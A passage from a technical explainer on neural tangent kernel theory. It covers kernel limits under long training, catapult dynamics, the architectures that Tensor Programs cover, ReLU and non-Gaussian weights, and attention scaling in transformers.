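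After long training, only the readout's share of the kernel remains, so the infinitely wide network approaches an SVM whose kernel is the covariance of the initial Gaussian process, not the NTK. This effect would be visible in the full-batch experiments only in long runs. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the readout weights shrink by at most 0.01% per step, so the lower layers' share would take at least about 3,500 steps to halve. Penalising the distance of all the weights from their initial values would avoid the problem.

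The jump in the hinge derivative also means that Chen and colleagues' bound on the gap between a finite network and its kernel machine doesn't cover the hinge loss. The bound applies only to losses whose derivative has a limited slope, and it grows exponentially with that slope.

The other is that an SVM usually places some training points exactly on the margin, where the derivative jumps. Take one training point with kernel value 1, label 1 and $C=2$. The output rises towards 2 when it is below 1 and falls towards 0 when it is above 1, so gradient flow stops at exactly 1. Subgradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 eventually alternates between about 0.95 and 1.05. A random start almost surely avoids the jump over a fixed number of steps, but long training with the hinge loss moves the output towards it.

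Later work has used the equivalence to certify that an attacker who alters the training data within some limit can't change a prediction. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) extended the equivalence to graph neural networks and computed certificates for the corresponding SVM. They state that the outputs of a network whose narrowest layer has width $h$ differ from the SVM's by at most order $\ln h/\sqrt h$, with high probability. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) takes the same approach to attacks on the labels. Both papers use the SVM's final solution and the same readout penalty. Their certificates are sound for the SVM, but apply to wide networks only if the equivalence holds at the end of training, when the penalty has had the most time to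 change the kernel.

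## Does the result survive unlimited training?

Theorem 5.3 fixes the number of training steps and then lets the width go to infinity. In practice, people choose a width and train until the loss stops falling. For the squared loss with a small enough learning rate, several groups have proved that the kernel stays fixed even then. For cross-entropy with ordinary labels, the kernel changes, and at large learning rates a finite network can converge where the kernel recursion diverges.

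### Which limit comes first

Theorem 5.3 implies that the gap between a network and its kernel limit at any fixed training step vanishes as the width $n$ grows. This is compatible with a gap of $t/\sqrt n$ after $t$ steps, which would eventually become large at any fixed width. Keeping that gap below 0.01 at step 1,000,000 would take a width of $10^{16}$. The theorem is also compatible with a gap of $(1-e^{-t})/\sqrt n$, which a width of 10,000 would keep below 0.01 forever.

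Describing a fully trained network takes a bound that holds at all times at once:

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\big|K_t(x,x')-\mathring K(x,x')\big|\to0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Whether the result survives unlimited training depends largely on how far the weights move from their initial values. The gradients of a wide network's output barely change near initialization, so the kernel stays nearly fixed as long as the total movement of the weights is bounded.

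Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied a network simple enough to make this explicit. It has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single training input, the number 1, so its output is $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt n$. Its kernel can still change, because the output multiplies one set of weights by the other. The kernel at the training input is $K=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/n$, which starts close to 2. Under gradient flow with learning rate 1,

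$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\chi K,\qquad \frac{dK}{dt}=-\frac{4\chi f}{n}.$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes both the time and the loss derivative. If the network starts with $f=0$ and $K=2$, the solution is

$$K=2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}.$$

In this network, the kernel depends on the current output, not on how long training has run, and it can move far from its initial value only if the output does. With the squared loss and a label of 1, the output converges to 1, so the kernel never rises by more than 0.5% at width 100 or 0.005% at width 10,000.

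### Squared loss

With more than one training example, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the kernel matrix decides how far the weights travel. If it is positive, the training error under a fixed kernel shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$. The speed of the weights is at most a constant times the error, so the total distance is at most that constant times

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}\,dt=\frac1{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

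This bound doesn't depend on the width or the training time.

In the first section's example, the two training inputs have labels 2 and 0, the outputs start at 0, and the kernel value between the inputs is 0.5. Under the fixed kernel, the weights end up about 2.3 from their starting point. If the kernel value were 0.99, that distance would be about 14, because the network would have to give very different outputs to nearly identical inputs. Both distances are small compared with the length of the weight vector, which grows with the width.

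Du and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2018 to control the kernel on the training inputs. Predicting a network's average error on new data requires the kernel approximation to hold at every possible input simultaneously. If the required width varies between inputs, there may be no single width that is enough for all of them. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, proved convergence uniformly over inputs and training time for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, extended this to deeper fully connected ReLU networks. They pointed out that two earlier papers on generalisation had overlooked the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. Lai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks*,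 covered residual networks. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, allowed the network to start from its usual random function rather than from zero.

These theorems require wider networks as the data get denser. For one-dimensional inputs, Lai, Xu and colleagues showed that the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs, so it is proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ equally spaced points on an interval.

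An all-time result also shows what the network has learned by the end of training. In the equally spaced case, a very wide network trained to convergence essentially joins the training points with straight lines, so it reproduces any noise in the labels. Stopping early avoids this and, for target functions that suit the kernel, gives an error of order $N^{-2/3}$, the best rate that any method could guarantee.

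Most of this work uses gradient flow or full-batch descent. For SGD, Allen-Zhu and colleagues' finite-width theorem gives similar control over the weights under the squared loss.

### Cross-entropy with hard labels

Classification datasets usually have hard labels, which give probability 1 to one class and 0 to the others. A network can match such a label exactly only if its output is infinite. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the output grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the output.

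This happens even if the kernel stays exactly fixed. With one training example, a kernel value of 1 and an initial output of 0, gradient flow on the logistic loss satisfies $f+e^f=t+1$. The output is about 4.6 at time 100, 9.2 at time 10,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000. The output grows like the logarithm of the training time, and the distance the weights must move grows with it.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the empirical kernel cannot stay near its limit under these conditions. Their theorem covers binary classification by ReLU networks with biases, either fully connected or with skip connections between fully connected layers. Training is by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss. For $N$ training examples, whatever the finite width and the initial weights, there are two inputs for which

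$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\big|K_t(x,x')-\mathring K(x,x')\big|\ge\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{2N^2}.$$

For instance, with two examples and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.5, the kernel must at some point be off by at least 0.0625, however wide the network is.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the kernel stays closer to its limit than this at every pair of training inputs, for all time. The kernel matrix has $N^2$ entries, so its smallest eigenvalue stays at least $\lambda_{\min}/2$. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate of at least this eigenvalue times the sum of the squared loss derivatives. That sum can approach zero only if the loss does too, so the loss must go to zero, and every training output must go to plus or minus infinity.

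But the output is a sum, over finitely many hidden units, of a readout weight times an activation. If the sum is unbounded, some readout weight or activation must be too. The kernel contains the squared activations, from the gradients with respect to the readout weights, and the squared readout weights, from the gradients with respect to the last hidden layer's biases. The kernel would therefore be unbounded, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed close to its limit.

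The argument proves that the kernel moves away from its limit, but not that it goes to infinity. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the rate of divergence open.

### Why both theorems are true

Theorem 5.3 allows cross-entropy, but it and this result can both be true if wider networks take longer to depart from the fixed kernel. Yang and Littwin choose a number of steps and then find a width at which the network follows the kernel for that long, whereas Yu and colleagues choose the width first and then find a time at which the kernel has changed.

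In the one-input linear network, we can calculate how long it takes. The formula $K=2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}$ still applies, so the kernel has risen by 10% when the output reaches about $0.46\sqrt n$. The output grows only logarithmically, so the time needed is roughly exponential in $\sqrt n$. These figures are an illustration for the logistic loss, with label 1 and learning rate 1:

| Width | Output when the kernel has risen by 10% | Time needed |
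|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | About 48 |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | About 900,000 |
| 10,000 | 45.8 | About $4\times10^{19}$ |

At width 10,000, nobody could run the training long enough to see the change. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that the kernel can change much sooner on real problems. In one, they placed six training inputs at equal distances around a circle, with labels alternating between 0 and 1, and trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points kept growing in size, and the kernel visibly moved away from its initial values. It probably moved much sooner than in the linear network because neighbouring inputs had opposite labels, so the weights had to move further to produce the same outputs. The kernel at initialisation behaved as the theory predicts, becoming more stable as they increased the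 width from 200 to 2,000.

They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.5, to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. The kernel values they tracked at three selected points also drifted away.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the NTK is a poor tool for studying classification. This is a fair conclusion about the end state of training on hard labels, where the fixed-kernel description fails at every finite width. It is too broad for training that stops after a set number of steps, and they accept that wide networks stay close to the kernel early in training.

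### Keeping the outputs finite

If infinite outputs cause the failure, then keeping them finite should prevent it. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that either of two changes to the training objective is enough. The first adds a penalty on the distance of the weights from their initial values $w_0$,

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2.$$

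The second, label smoothing, keeps the ordinary loss but gives every class a positive target probability, for example 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

In both cases, with high probability over the initial weights, the network's outputs stay within order $(\log n)^c/\sqrt n$ of those of its linearised version, the first-order Taylor expansion around $w_0$, which has a fixed kernel. The bound holds at every input and for all time, and $c$ depends only on the architecture. For cross-entropy with one output per class and no penalty, the bound applies to the predicted probabilities rather than the raw outputs, because adding the same number to every output doesn't change the probabilities. The theorem assumes gradient flow and a smooth activation function, so unlike Yu and colleagues' theorem, it doesn't cover ReLU.

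The penalty works by making the whole objective curve upwards around the starting weights. The second derivative of the objective has three parts:

- a part from the curvature of the loss, which is never negative because the loss is convex in the outputs;
- a part from the curvature of the network, which can be negative but is at most of order $(\log n)^c/\sqrt n$;
- the penalty's own contribution, $\beta$.

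Once the network is wide enough for the second part to be smaller than $\beta/2$, the total is at least $\beta/2$ in every direction. The gradient then decays exponentially, and the weights travel a finite distance, at most of order $1/\beta$. This argument doesn't need the kernel matrix to have a positive smallest eigenvalue, but a weaker penalty requires a wider network.

The penalty also changes what the network learns, because it adds a term $-\beta(f_t-f_0)$ to the limiting kernel gradient flow. This term pulls the function back towards its initial value $f_0$. For a single training example with kernel value 2 and $\beta=0.01$, the output stops at about 3.9, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 98% for the correct class.

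Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the distance from zero, does not have the same effect. Plenk and colleagues cite an earlier result that gradient flow with weight decay eventually drives an infinitely wide network's output to zero everywhere. In Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' work on support vector machines, the penalty on the readout weights had a related problem.

Label smoothing makes training behave more like it does with the squared loss. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is smallest at a finite output, $\log 9\approx2.2$. Its derivative decays exponentially during training if the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive. In the one-input linear network, the kernel would end up 2.4% above its starting value at width 100 and 0.024% above at width 10,000.

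The guaranteed decay can be extremely slow, though. Its rate is proportional to a constant that measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. For a single example with a starting output of 0, this constant is $2^{-11}$ in the proof if the smaller target is 0.1, and $2^{-101}$ if it is 0.01. These are worst-case values, but they show why light smoothing gives little protection at ordinary widths.

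Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even MNIST experiment with a four-layer network and tracked the kernel at three inputs. With hard labels the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With label smoothing it settled down, but at values noticeably different from the initial ones. With a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width. In a separate test with one-dimensional inputs and three classes, the kernel of the raw outputs also stayed constant. (They treat the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, as part of the loss.)

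### Learning rates that are too large

SGD and full-batch descent can overshoot, unlike gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps. With the squared loss, full-batch descent under a fixed kernel diverges if the step size $\eta$ is above 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. A wide enough network follows this divergence for any fixed number of steps, but later departs from it.

Lewkowycz and colleagues worked out the answer for the same one-input linear network, with the squared loss and a label of 0. Its exact updates are

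$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta K_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big)f_t,\qquad K_{t+1}=K_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta K_t-4).$$

If $f_t$ stays at a fixed size, the terms containing $1/n$ vanish as the width grows, so the kernel stays constant and each step multiplies the output by $1-\eta K_0$. If $\eta$ is between $2/K_0$ and $4/K_0$, the output grows exponentially. It reaches order $\sqrt n$ after a number of steps of order $\log n$, and $f_t^2/n$ is then no longer small. The kernel now decreases, because $\eta K_t-4$ in the second equation is negative. Once the kernel is below $2/\eta$, the output can shrink and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

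For example, start with an output of 1 and a kernel of 2, and use a learning rate of 1.5. The kernel recursion multiplies the output by $-2$ at every step. The table compares it with a network of width 10,000:

| Step | Output of the kernel recursion | Output at width 10,000 | Kernel at width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 64 | 52.2 | 1.80 |
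| 7 | $-128$ | $-56.7$ | 1.27 |
| 8 | 256 | 10.2 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The network follows the recursion closely for about four steps and then departs from it permanently. Making the network 100 times wider would delay the departure by only three or four steps, because the output doubles at each step. With cross-entropy and hard labels, the departure time in the linear network was exponential in $\sqrt n$. Lewkowycz and colleagues note that their analysis requires a different limit from the usual one, in which the number of steps grows like $\log n$ as the width $n$ increases. Above $4/K_0$, the second equation raises the kernel instead of lowering it, and the network also diverges.

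The same three ranges of learning rates appeared in practical networks trained by SGD on the squared loss, including a fully connected network on MNIST and a residual network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps. For ReLU networks, the largest usable learning rate was about 12, rather than 4, divided by the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. With a fixed number of training steps, the best test accuracy always came from learning rates above the point where the kernel recursion diverges. This comparison favours large learning rates, which move the weights further per step. With proportionally more steps for smaller rates, the advantage of large rates disappeared for a convolutional network but remained for the residual one.

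After the catapult, training can again approximate kernel gradient descent, but with a kernel that differs from the infinite-width NTK. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 512 MNIST images and replaced it with its linearised version after ten steps. The linearised version matched the full network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4 divided by the kernel's largest initial eigenvalue.

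Later work found related effects in other settings. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a catapult effect for the logistic and exponential losses, under certain conditions on the separability of the two classes. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) examines a parametrisation designed to keep feature learning independent of width. Under this parametrisation, width does not affect whether a catapult occurs, and deep networks can catapult even at infinite width.

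Cross-entropy tolerates large learning rates in another way, because its derivative stays bounded however large the outputs become. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, studied networks without the $1/\sqrt n$ factors of the NTK parametrisation. There, the learning rate must shrink like $1/n$ to keep the outputs from growing with width. With the squared loss, wide networks can't be trained at rates that shrink more slowly, but Haas and colleagues proved that with cross-entropy, fully connected networks remain trainable at rates that shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$. The outputs diverge as the width grows, but the loss, gradients and activations do not. At a rate of order $1/\sqrt n$, the hidden layers learn features however wide the network is, so the kernel regime no longer applies.

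Their experiments suggest that this is closer to ordinary practice than the kernel regime. In fully connected networks on MNIST and GPT-style language models, the best learning rate shrank more slowly with width than $1/n$. Catapults alone could not explain the slower decline, because the largest stable learning rate still shrank like $1/n$ in the two-layer linear model with the squared loss and this parametrisation.

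## Which architectures are covered?

Theorem 5.3 covers every network that a Tensor Program can represent. Yang and Littwin name these examples:

- multilayer perceptrons, another name for fully connected networks
- convolutional networks
- recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control how much they remember
- networks with residual or dense connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it
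- networks with batch normalisation
- graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes of a graph
- networks with attention, the main component of transformers

Any combination of these is also covered, with any pattern of shared weights. Layer normalisation isn't on the list, but an appendix shows how to write it as a program.

Yang and Littwin call a result architecturally universal if it holds for every reasonable architecture, and they define "reasonable" as expressible in a Tensor Program. Universality here is therefore a matter of definition, not the finding of a survey of many networks. The definition is useful because Tensor Programs can express a broad range of architectures. Yang and Littwin expect them to cover future architectures too, though someone still has to write the program for each new one.

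### Four architectures as programs

**Convolution.** A convolutional layer with $n$ channels has a vector $x_p$ of length $n$ at each pixel position $p$. In one dimension, a filter that spans three positions consists of three $n\times n$ matrices:

$$h_p = W_{-1}x_{p-1}+W_0x_p+W_1x_{p+1}.$$

The same three matrices act at every position. As the network widens, the number of channels grows, while the image and the filter stay the same size. Graph networks work in much the same way. Each node has one vector, and a shared matrix multiplies the sum of its neighbours' vectors.

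The kernel depends on how the readout treats the positions. Suppose the pixels form a ring, every activation is the identity, only the filter trains, and each image has a single pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros. The filter's share of the kernel is then:

| Readout | Image with itself | Image with a shifted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random weights for each position | 3 | 0 |
| One weight vector applied to the sum over positions | 3 | 3 |

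With separate readout weights for each position, the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated, so only matching positions contribute to the kernel. A training step on one image then has no effect on the output at the shifted copy. With this readout, giving every position its own filter would leave the kernel unchanged, so sharing the filter makes no difference at infinite width. With the summed readout, a step on one image changes both outputs equally.

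**Recurrence.** A simple recurrent network updates its state by $s_t=\phi(Ws_{t-1}+u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input layer's response to item $t$. The program multiplies by the same $W$ once per item. LSTM and GRU gates multiply vectors coordinate by coordinate, which is another coordinatewise function.

Yang derived the kernel for a recurrent network that produces its output after the last item. With $g_t=Ws_{t-1}$ and primes for the second sequence, the share of $W$ is

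$$\sum_{t,r}\mathbb E\big[Z^{dg_t}Z^{dg'_r}\big]\;\mathbb E\big[Z^{s_{t-1}}Z^{s'_{r-1}}\big].$$

The first factor is zero unless steps $t$ and $r$ are equally far from the end of their sequences, because otherwise the two gradients have passed through $W^\top$ a different number of times. For example, if one input is "The brown fox jumps over the dog" and the other adds "quick" before "brown" and "lazy" before "dog", the kernel pairs "dog" with "dog", "the" with "lazy", and "over" with "the". Earlier words still affect each pair's contribution, because each state depends on everything the network has read so far. If the output averages all the states instead, every step in one sentence pairs with every step in the other.

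These two sentences come from an experiment in *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019), which proved that untrained networks of all these architectures tend to Gaussian processes as their width grows. Yang fed them to random recurrent networks of width 1,000 that produced an output after every word. The theory predicts that all 16 outputs are jointly normal. The simulated distribution of the two final outputs matched the prediction, and the covariances in individual networks typically varied by less than a tenth of their predicted values.

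**Layer normalisation.** This takes two averages over the width, the mean $m$ of the coordinates of $h$ and their variance $s$, and then applies the coordinatewise function

$$\frac{h_i-m}{\sqrt{s+\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. It needs the extended language, because $m$ and $s$ are scalars that the program computes along the way. Both keep their initial limits throughout training.

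**Batch normalisation.** Here the mean and variance run over the $B$ examples in the batch, separately for each unit. For unit $i$ and example $b$, the result is

$$\frac{h_i^b-m_i}{\sqrt{s_i+\varepsilon}},\qquad m_i=\frac1B\sum_{c=1}^B h_i^c,\quad s_i=\frac1B\sum_{c=1}^B(h_i^c-m_i)^2.$$

This is the same function of $B$ numbers at every unit, so the basic language is enough as long as $B$ stays fixed. An example's output depends on the rest of its batch, and so does its kernel value with any other example. To compute the Gaussian process kernel of such a network for 64 images, Yang had to specify that they came in two batches of 32.

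To check the formulas, Yang also simulated 100 random networks at each of several widths from 32 to 8,192. For a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation, the distance between the simulated and predicted Gaussian process kernels fell roughly as one over the square root of the width. In a similar check in a 2020 paper, Yang found that the NTKs of a recurrent network, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation approached their predicted limits.

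Several of these kernels were derived before the general theorem. Yang and Littwin credit Arora and colleagues (2019) with the convolutional kernel, Alemohammad and colleagues (2020) with the recurrent kernel, and Du, Hou and colleagues (2019) with the graph kernel. They describe these derivations as informal and say that none of the papers proved NTKInit or NTKTrain for its architecture.

### Conditions on the network

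Every hidden width must go to infinity, and the ratios between widths must stay fixed. Suppose the weight matrix $W$ maps a layer of $n$ units to a layer of $2n$ units, and its entries have variance $1/n$. Each coordinate of $W^\top b$ is a sum of $2n$ terms, so its variance is twice the mean square of $b$. This factor is the ratio of the two widths, so fixing the ratio keeps it at 2 as the network grows.

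For the forward pass at initialisation, *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit by a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt m$ over all hidden widths $m$. The bound goes to zero as the narrowest hidden layer grows without limit, whatever the ratios between the widths. The result allows shared weights but requires every coordinatewise function to be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

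The number of layers must stay fixed, as must the number of items in a sequence, pixels in an image or nodes in a graph. Each layer, item, pixel or node adds instructions to the program, and the Master Theorem applies only to programs of fixed length. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) showed that, under some conditions on the weights, an untrained fully connected network can keep its Gaussian limit while its depth grows like $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the width. This growth is very slow. Up to a constant factor, the depth is 2.7 at width $10^6$ and 3.4 at width $10^{12}$.

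The number of outputs must also stay fixed, because each output adds its own backward pass to the program. With several outputs, the kernel for a pair of inputs is a matrix with one row and one column per output. The readout weights of different outputs are independent, so in the limit the off-diagonal entries vanish and the diagonal entries are equal. Every output therefore has the same kernel, and the outputs affect one another only through the loss. Under cross-entropy, for example, raising one class's output changes the loss derivative for every other class.

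The readout must be linear, and its weights must meet Yang's condition for gradient independence. The Gaussian limit of the initial function depends on the same condition. *Tensor Programs* papers use "readout" broadly. In the first, *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), it means any linear layer that turns hidden states into an output vector, so a recurrent network can apply its readout after every item.

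The main proof freezes the biases and the input layer. The appendix covers trained input matrices but doesn't address biases separately. Its argument also applies to trained biases, because a bias vector is equivalent to an input matrix applied to a constant input of 1.

### Using a matrix and its transpose

Some autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, encode with a matrix $W$ and decode with $W^\top$. Yang's 2019 theorem excluded these networks. Yang and Littwin include them but only outline the proof for this case.

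In a linear network with output $v\cdot W^\top Wx/\sqrt n$, decoding with $W^\top$ instead of a separate matrix doubles the variance of the initial output. If $x$ has mean square 1, then $W^\top Wx$ is approximately $x$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so its mean square is 2. With a separate decoding matrix, there would be no copy of $x$ and the mean square would be 1.

The kernel changes less. For an input paired with itself, the contributions are:

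| Source | Tied matrices | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 1 | 1 |
| Decoding | 1 | 1 |
| Readout | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The tied matrix receives a gradient from each of its two uses. The cross term between these gradients is proportional to the square of $v\cdot x/n$, which vanishes because the readout weights are independent of $x$.

### Is ReLU covered?

The jump in ReLU's derivative keeps it out of the written proof for training, but not out of the results for untrained networks:

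| Result | Requirement on the coordinatewise functions | Does ReLU qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process limit of the untrained network | Growth slower than about $e^{x^2}$ | Yes |
| Kernel at initialisation | Polynomial growth, for the derivatives too | Yes |
| Kernel during training | Pseudo-Lipschitz derivatives | No |

The first two results need no smoothness at all. The third needs it because the training program's functions also depend on scalars.

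Yang and Littwin mention a version of the Master Theorem, from *Tensor Programs III*, that assumes rank stability instead of smoothness. The proof of the Master Theorem inverts the matrix of inner products between the vectors that $W$ has already multiplied. If two of these vectors differ at every finite width but coincide in the limit, the matrix loses rank in the limit and the inversion becomes unstable. Rank stability rules this out. Yang and Littwin think it should hold in general, but they call it subtle to check and use the smoothness condition instead.

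A simple count suggests that the kernel stays nearly fixed at large width despite the jump in ReLU's derivative. When the one-hidden-layer ReLU network trains for one step on an input of length 1, with a loss derivative of $-1$ and a learning rate of 1, each active unit's hidden value moves by $v_i/\sqrt n$. The unit switches off if this takes the value below zero, which happens to a given unit with probability $1/(2\pi\sqrt n)$. About 16 units switch off at width 10,000, and about 160 at width 1,000,000. Their number grows with width, but each has a weight of $1/n$ in the kernel, so together they change it by only order $1/\sqrt n$.

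The finite-width theorems of Du and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this kind of count in proofs for fully connected ReLU networks, and the later work on unlimited training covers some residual networks. Those theorems don't extend to batch normalisation or attention. For ReLU networks with these components, there is good reason to expect the kernel to stay fixed during training, but the written proof of Theorem 5.3 doesn't establish it.

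Many other activations qualify, including the hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers) and the square of ReLU, whose derivative has a corner but no jump. Leaky ReLU and max pooling fail for the same reason as ReLU.

Batch normalisation needs its constant $\varepsilon$ for a similar reason. With a batch of two and $\varepsilon=0$, the larger of each unit's two values becomes 1 and the smaller becomes $-1$. This function jumps when the two values cross and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Any positive $\varepsilon$ makes the function smooth.

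Golikov and Yang, in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (2022), suggest replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which differs from ReLU by at most $\log 2/\beta$, or about 0.007 for $\beta=100$. The theorem then applies for any fixed $\beta$. This doesn't prove the result for ReLU itself, because the width at which the limit becomes accurate could grow with $\beta$.

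### Weights that are not Gaussian

Many practitioners draw initial weights from a uniform or truncated normal distribution. The proof of the Master Theorem doesn't cover these distributions, because it relies on Gaussian matrices remaining Gaussian when conditioned on linear constraints.

Golikov and Yang found a way around the problem. They start from a program with Gaussian matrices, where the limits are known, and gradually rotate each matrix into a non-Gaussian one:

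$$A(t)=\tilde A\cos\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}t\big)+A\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}t\big),\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

Here $\tilde A$ is Gaussian and $A$ is an independent matrix whose entries have the same mean and variance but a different distribution. The variance of the entries stays constant along the path because the squares of the sine and cosine sum to 1. Each entry is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, which removes the largest terms from the rate at which the program's scalars change and leaves a rate of order $1/\sqrt n$. Every scalar therefore has the same limit at both ends.

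If two dimensions of a parameter array grow with the width, as in a hidden weight matrix, the result depends only on the mean and variance of the array's entries. If at most one dimension grows, as with input weights, readout weights and biases, the result can depend on the exact distribution of the entries.

The sine network from earlier illustrates the difference. With the readout frozen, its kernel between an input of length 1 and itself was 0.568. Suppose the input weights are now 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, which gives them the same mean and variance as before. The kernel then depends on how the input spreads its length over its coordinates:

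| Input | Kernel with random signs | Kernel with Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of 1 | 0.292 | 0.568 |
| Four coordinates of 1/2 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Sixteen coordinates of 1/4 | 0.562 | 0.568 |

When $x$ has more coordinates, $u\cdot x$ is a sum of more independent terms and is closer to normal, so the distribution of the input weights matters less. Golikov and Yang make the same point about data with many input dimensions.

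The training theorem also extends to wide networks with non-Gaussian hidden matrices, which follow kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel if the loss has a continuous derivative. The input weights, readout weights and biases must be smooth functions of Gaussian variables, which allows, for example, a uniform distribution. This extension needs a stronger smoothness condition, because the coordinatewise functions must have derivatives of every order, all with at most polynomial growth. This excludes ReLU and its square. Yang and Littwin's 2023 paper on other optimisers also treats Gaussian and non-Gaussian weights as separate settings.

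Celli's recent theorem requires less smoothness but applies only to untrained networks. It covers fully connected networks whose weights are independent and identically distributed with enough finite moments. The activation only has to be Lipschitz, so ReLU qualifies. For a single input, the distance between the network's output and its Gaussian limit is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The same rate holds for several inputs at once under further conditions on the activation's derivative and the limiting covariance.

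## Does it hold for transformers?

Theorem 5.3 covers transformers only if they scale their attention scores in an unusual way that freezes the attention pattern during training. With the usual scaling and a single head, the kernel is random at initialisation and keeps changing during training, however wide the network is. Using many heads probably restores a fixed kernel, but the proofs so far cover much less than Theorem 5.3.

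### How attention works

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector $x_i$ for each one. Attention layers pass information between these vectors. From each $x_i$ the layer computes a query $q_i=W^Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W^Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W^Vx_i$. The score $c_{ij}$ is the inner product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by some power of their length. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of the values:

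$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{c_{il}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j.$$

The attention weights depend on the input, so a token can attend to different tokens in different sentences. Many language models also apply a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones.

Most transformers run several of these computations in parallel. Each one is a head with its own matrices, and an output matrix $W^O$ combines the results. The original transformer had 8 heads with queries and keys of length 64, and GPT-3 had 96 heads with queries and keys of length 128 (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025, *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*).

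### Two ways to scale the scores

Suppose queries and keys each have $n$ coordinates, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their inner product is a sum of $n$ terms of variance 1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt n$. Practical transformers divide the inner product by $\sqrt n$, which gives the attention scores a standard deviation of 1 at every width. In the papers that introduced attention to Tensor Programs, Yang divided by $n$ instead. The scores then have standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which falls from 0.125 at $n=64$ to about 0.016 at $n=4{,}096$.

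The table shows the effect on one token that attends to four tokens, if its scores under square-root scaling are 1, 0, 0 and $-1$:

| Scaling | Attention weights |
|---|---|
| Divide by $\sqrt n$ | 0.53, 0.20, 0.20, 0.07 |
| Divide by $n$, with $n=64$ | 0.28, 0.25, 0.25, 0.22 |
| Divide by $n$, with $n=4{,}096$ | 0.254, 0.250, 0.250, 0.246 |

In the limit, every score is zero and every token receives the plain average of all the values. With a causal mask, token $i$ receives the average of the first $i$ values. Skip connections still carry each token's own vector past the layer, so the tokens don't become identical. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Infinite attention* that without skip connections, the layer leads to the same Gaussian process as global average pooling, which averages over all positions.

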